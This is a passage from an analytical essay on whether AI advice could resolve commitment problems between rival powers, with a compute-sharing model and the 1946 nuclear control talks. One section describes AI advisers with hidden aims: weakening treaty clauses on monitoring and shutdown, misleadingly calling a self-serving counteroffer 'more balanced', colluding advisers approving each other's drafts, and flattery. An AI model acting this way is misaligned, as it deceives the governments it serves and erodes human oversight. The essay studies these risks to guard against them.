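Better forecasts can ease or worsen a commitment problem. In the earlier ten-period example, the follower has reason to fight once the leader's later chance of winning passes about 0.56. Good advice could prevent a war if the follower fears that chance is 0.9 when it is really 0.52, but could start one if the follower believes it is 0.5 when it is really 0.9.

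An adviser might also have aims that its user doesn't share. Its developer could have trained it to favour the company, perhaps by arguing against a rule that companies must publish their algorithms. A ministry could give it the wrong goal, such as getting a signature by Friday. Or training could have produced goals that nobody intended. The last possibility matters especially here because the settlement would decide how closely people monitor AI systems and when they shut them down. An adviser that preferred less oversight would have a reason to weaken those clauses.

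Nobody seems to have measured how often AI advisers would mislead the governments they advise. Models do sometimes misdescribe their offers. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the model's own share from 27 to 93 per cent. Misleading an opponent is very different from misleading one's own user, and in this case the opponent objected and got a fairer deal. But a government might miss a subtler change in a 200-page treaty. If both governments used models with the same hidden aim, each adviser would approve the other's draft, and the leaders could take this as a sign that the text was sound. A trusted AI mediator with such an aim would be an even greater risk, since it would know both sides' limits and could steer both governments at once.

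Governments could reduce the danger by having people write the clauses on monitoring and shutdown, and using AI only to look for gaps in them. They would lose some of the benefit of AI drafting in the part of the treaty where mistakes would do the most harm.

### What could better advice have changed in 1946?

The United States wanted to survey the world's uranium and set up controls before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A good adviser could probably have improved on both plans. It might have suggested that surveyors keep their maps of Soviet deposits sealed until the bombs were gone, so that American planners could not use the maps to choose targets. It could also have proposed smaller steps. The United States had about seven bombs, so it could have handed one to the United Nations each time surveyors mapped another seventh of the Soviet deposits.

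These ideas would have dealt with part of the problem. But if the deal had collapsed after three steps, the United States could have built three more bombs, while the Soviet Union could not have made its mapped sites secret again if the seal had failed. Offering one bomb in seven would also have revealed how few the Americans had. Someone would have had to hold the sealed maps, and the Soviet adviser Skobel'tsyn expected any controlling body to be American in practice. A Chinese official might say the same today about an AI mediator built in San Francisco.

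American officials had also ignored good human advice, both on the veto and on how soon other countries could build a bomb. An AI might have persuaded them on the timing, but only if General Groves had shown it his secret files. A flattering AI might have agreed with him that the American nuclear monopoly would last.

Advice could have done least to change each side's expectations about the future, since neither could rule out the other building bombs later. A very good adviser might have told Stalin to keep the talks going, admit no inspectors and finish the bomb, which is roughly what he did.

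### Is a commitment problem just a lack of good ideas?

The best argument against this conclusion is that commitment problems can also come from ignorance. In the ten-period example, the leader gets 505 if it shares enough compute to prevent a fight, and 490 if the follower fights at once. A leader that lets the fight happen has missed a better option, and an adviser could point it out. AI might also invent cheaper inspections or safer ways to exchange concessions.

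This is a good reason to seek advice before the balance of power shifts. But the leader gets 820 if it shares nothing and the follower backs down, so it should share only if it thinks the chance of a fight is above about 95 per cent. Between nuclear powers, where fighting could destroy both, a well-advised leader might reasonably think a fight much less likely and keep its advantage. The follower would also need inspectors to prove that the leader had no hidden chips. Advice could solve the problem if the follower's threat were believable and the leader's strength were easy to share and check. Chips can be shared and checked to some extent, but a secret advance in algorithms is not easy to share or check.
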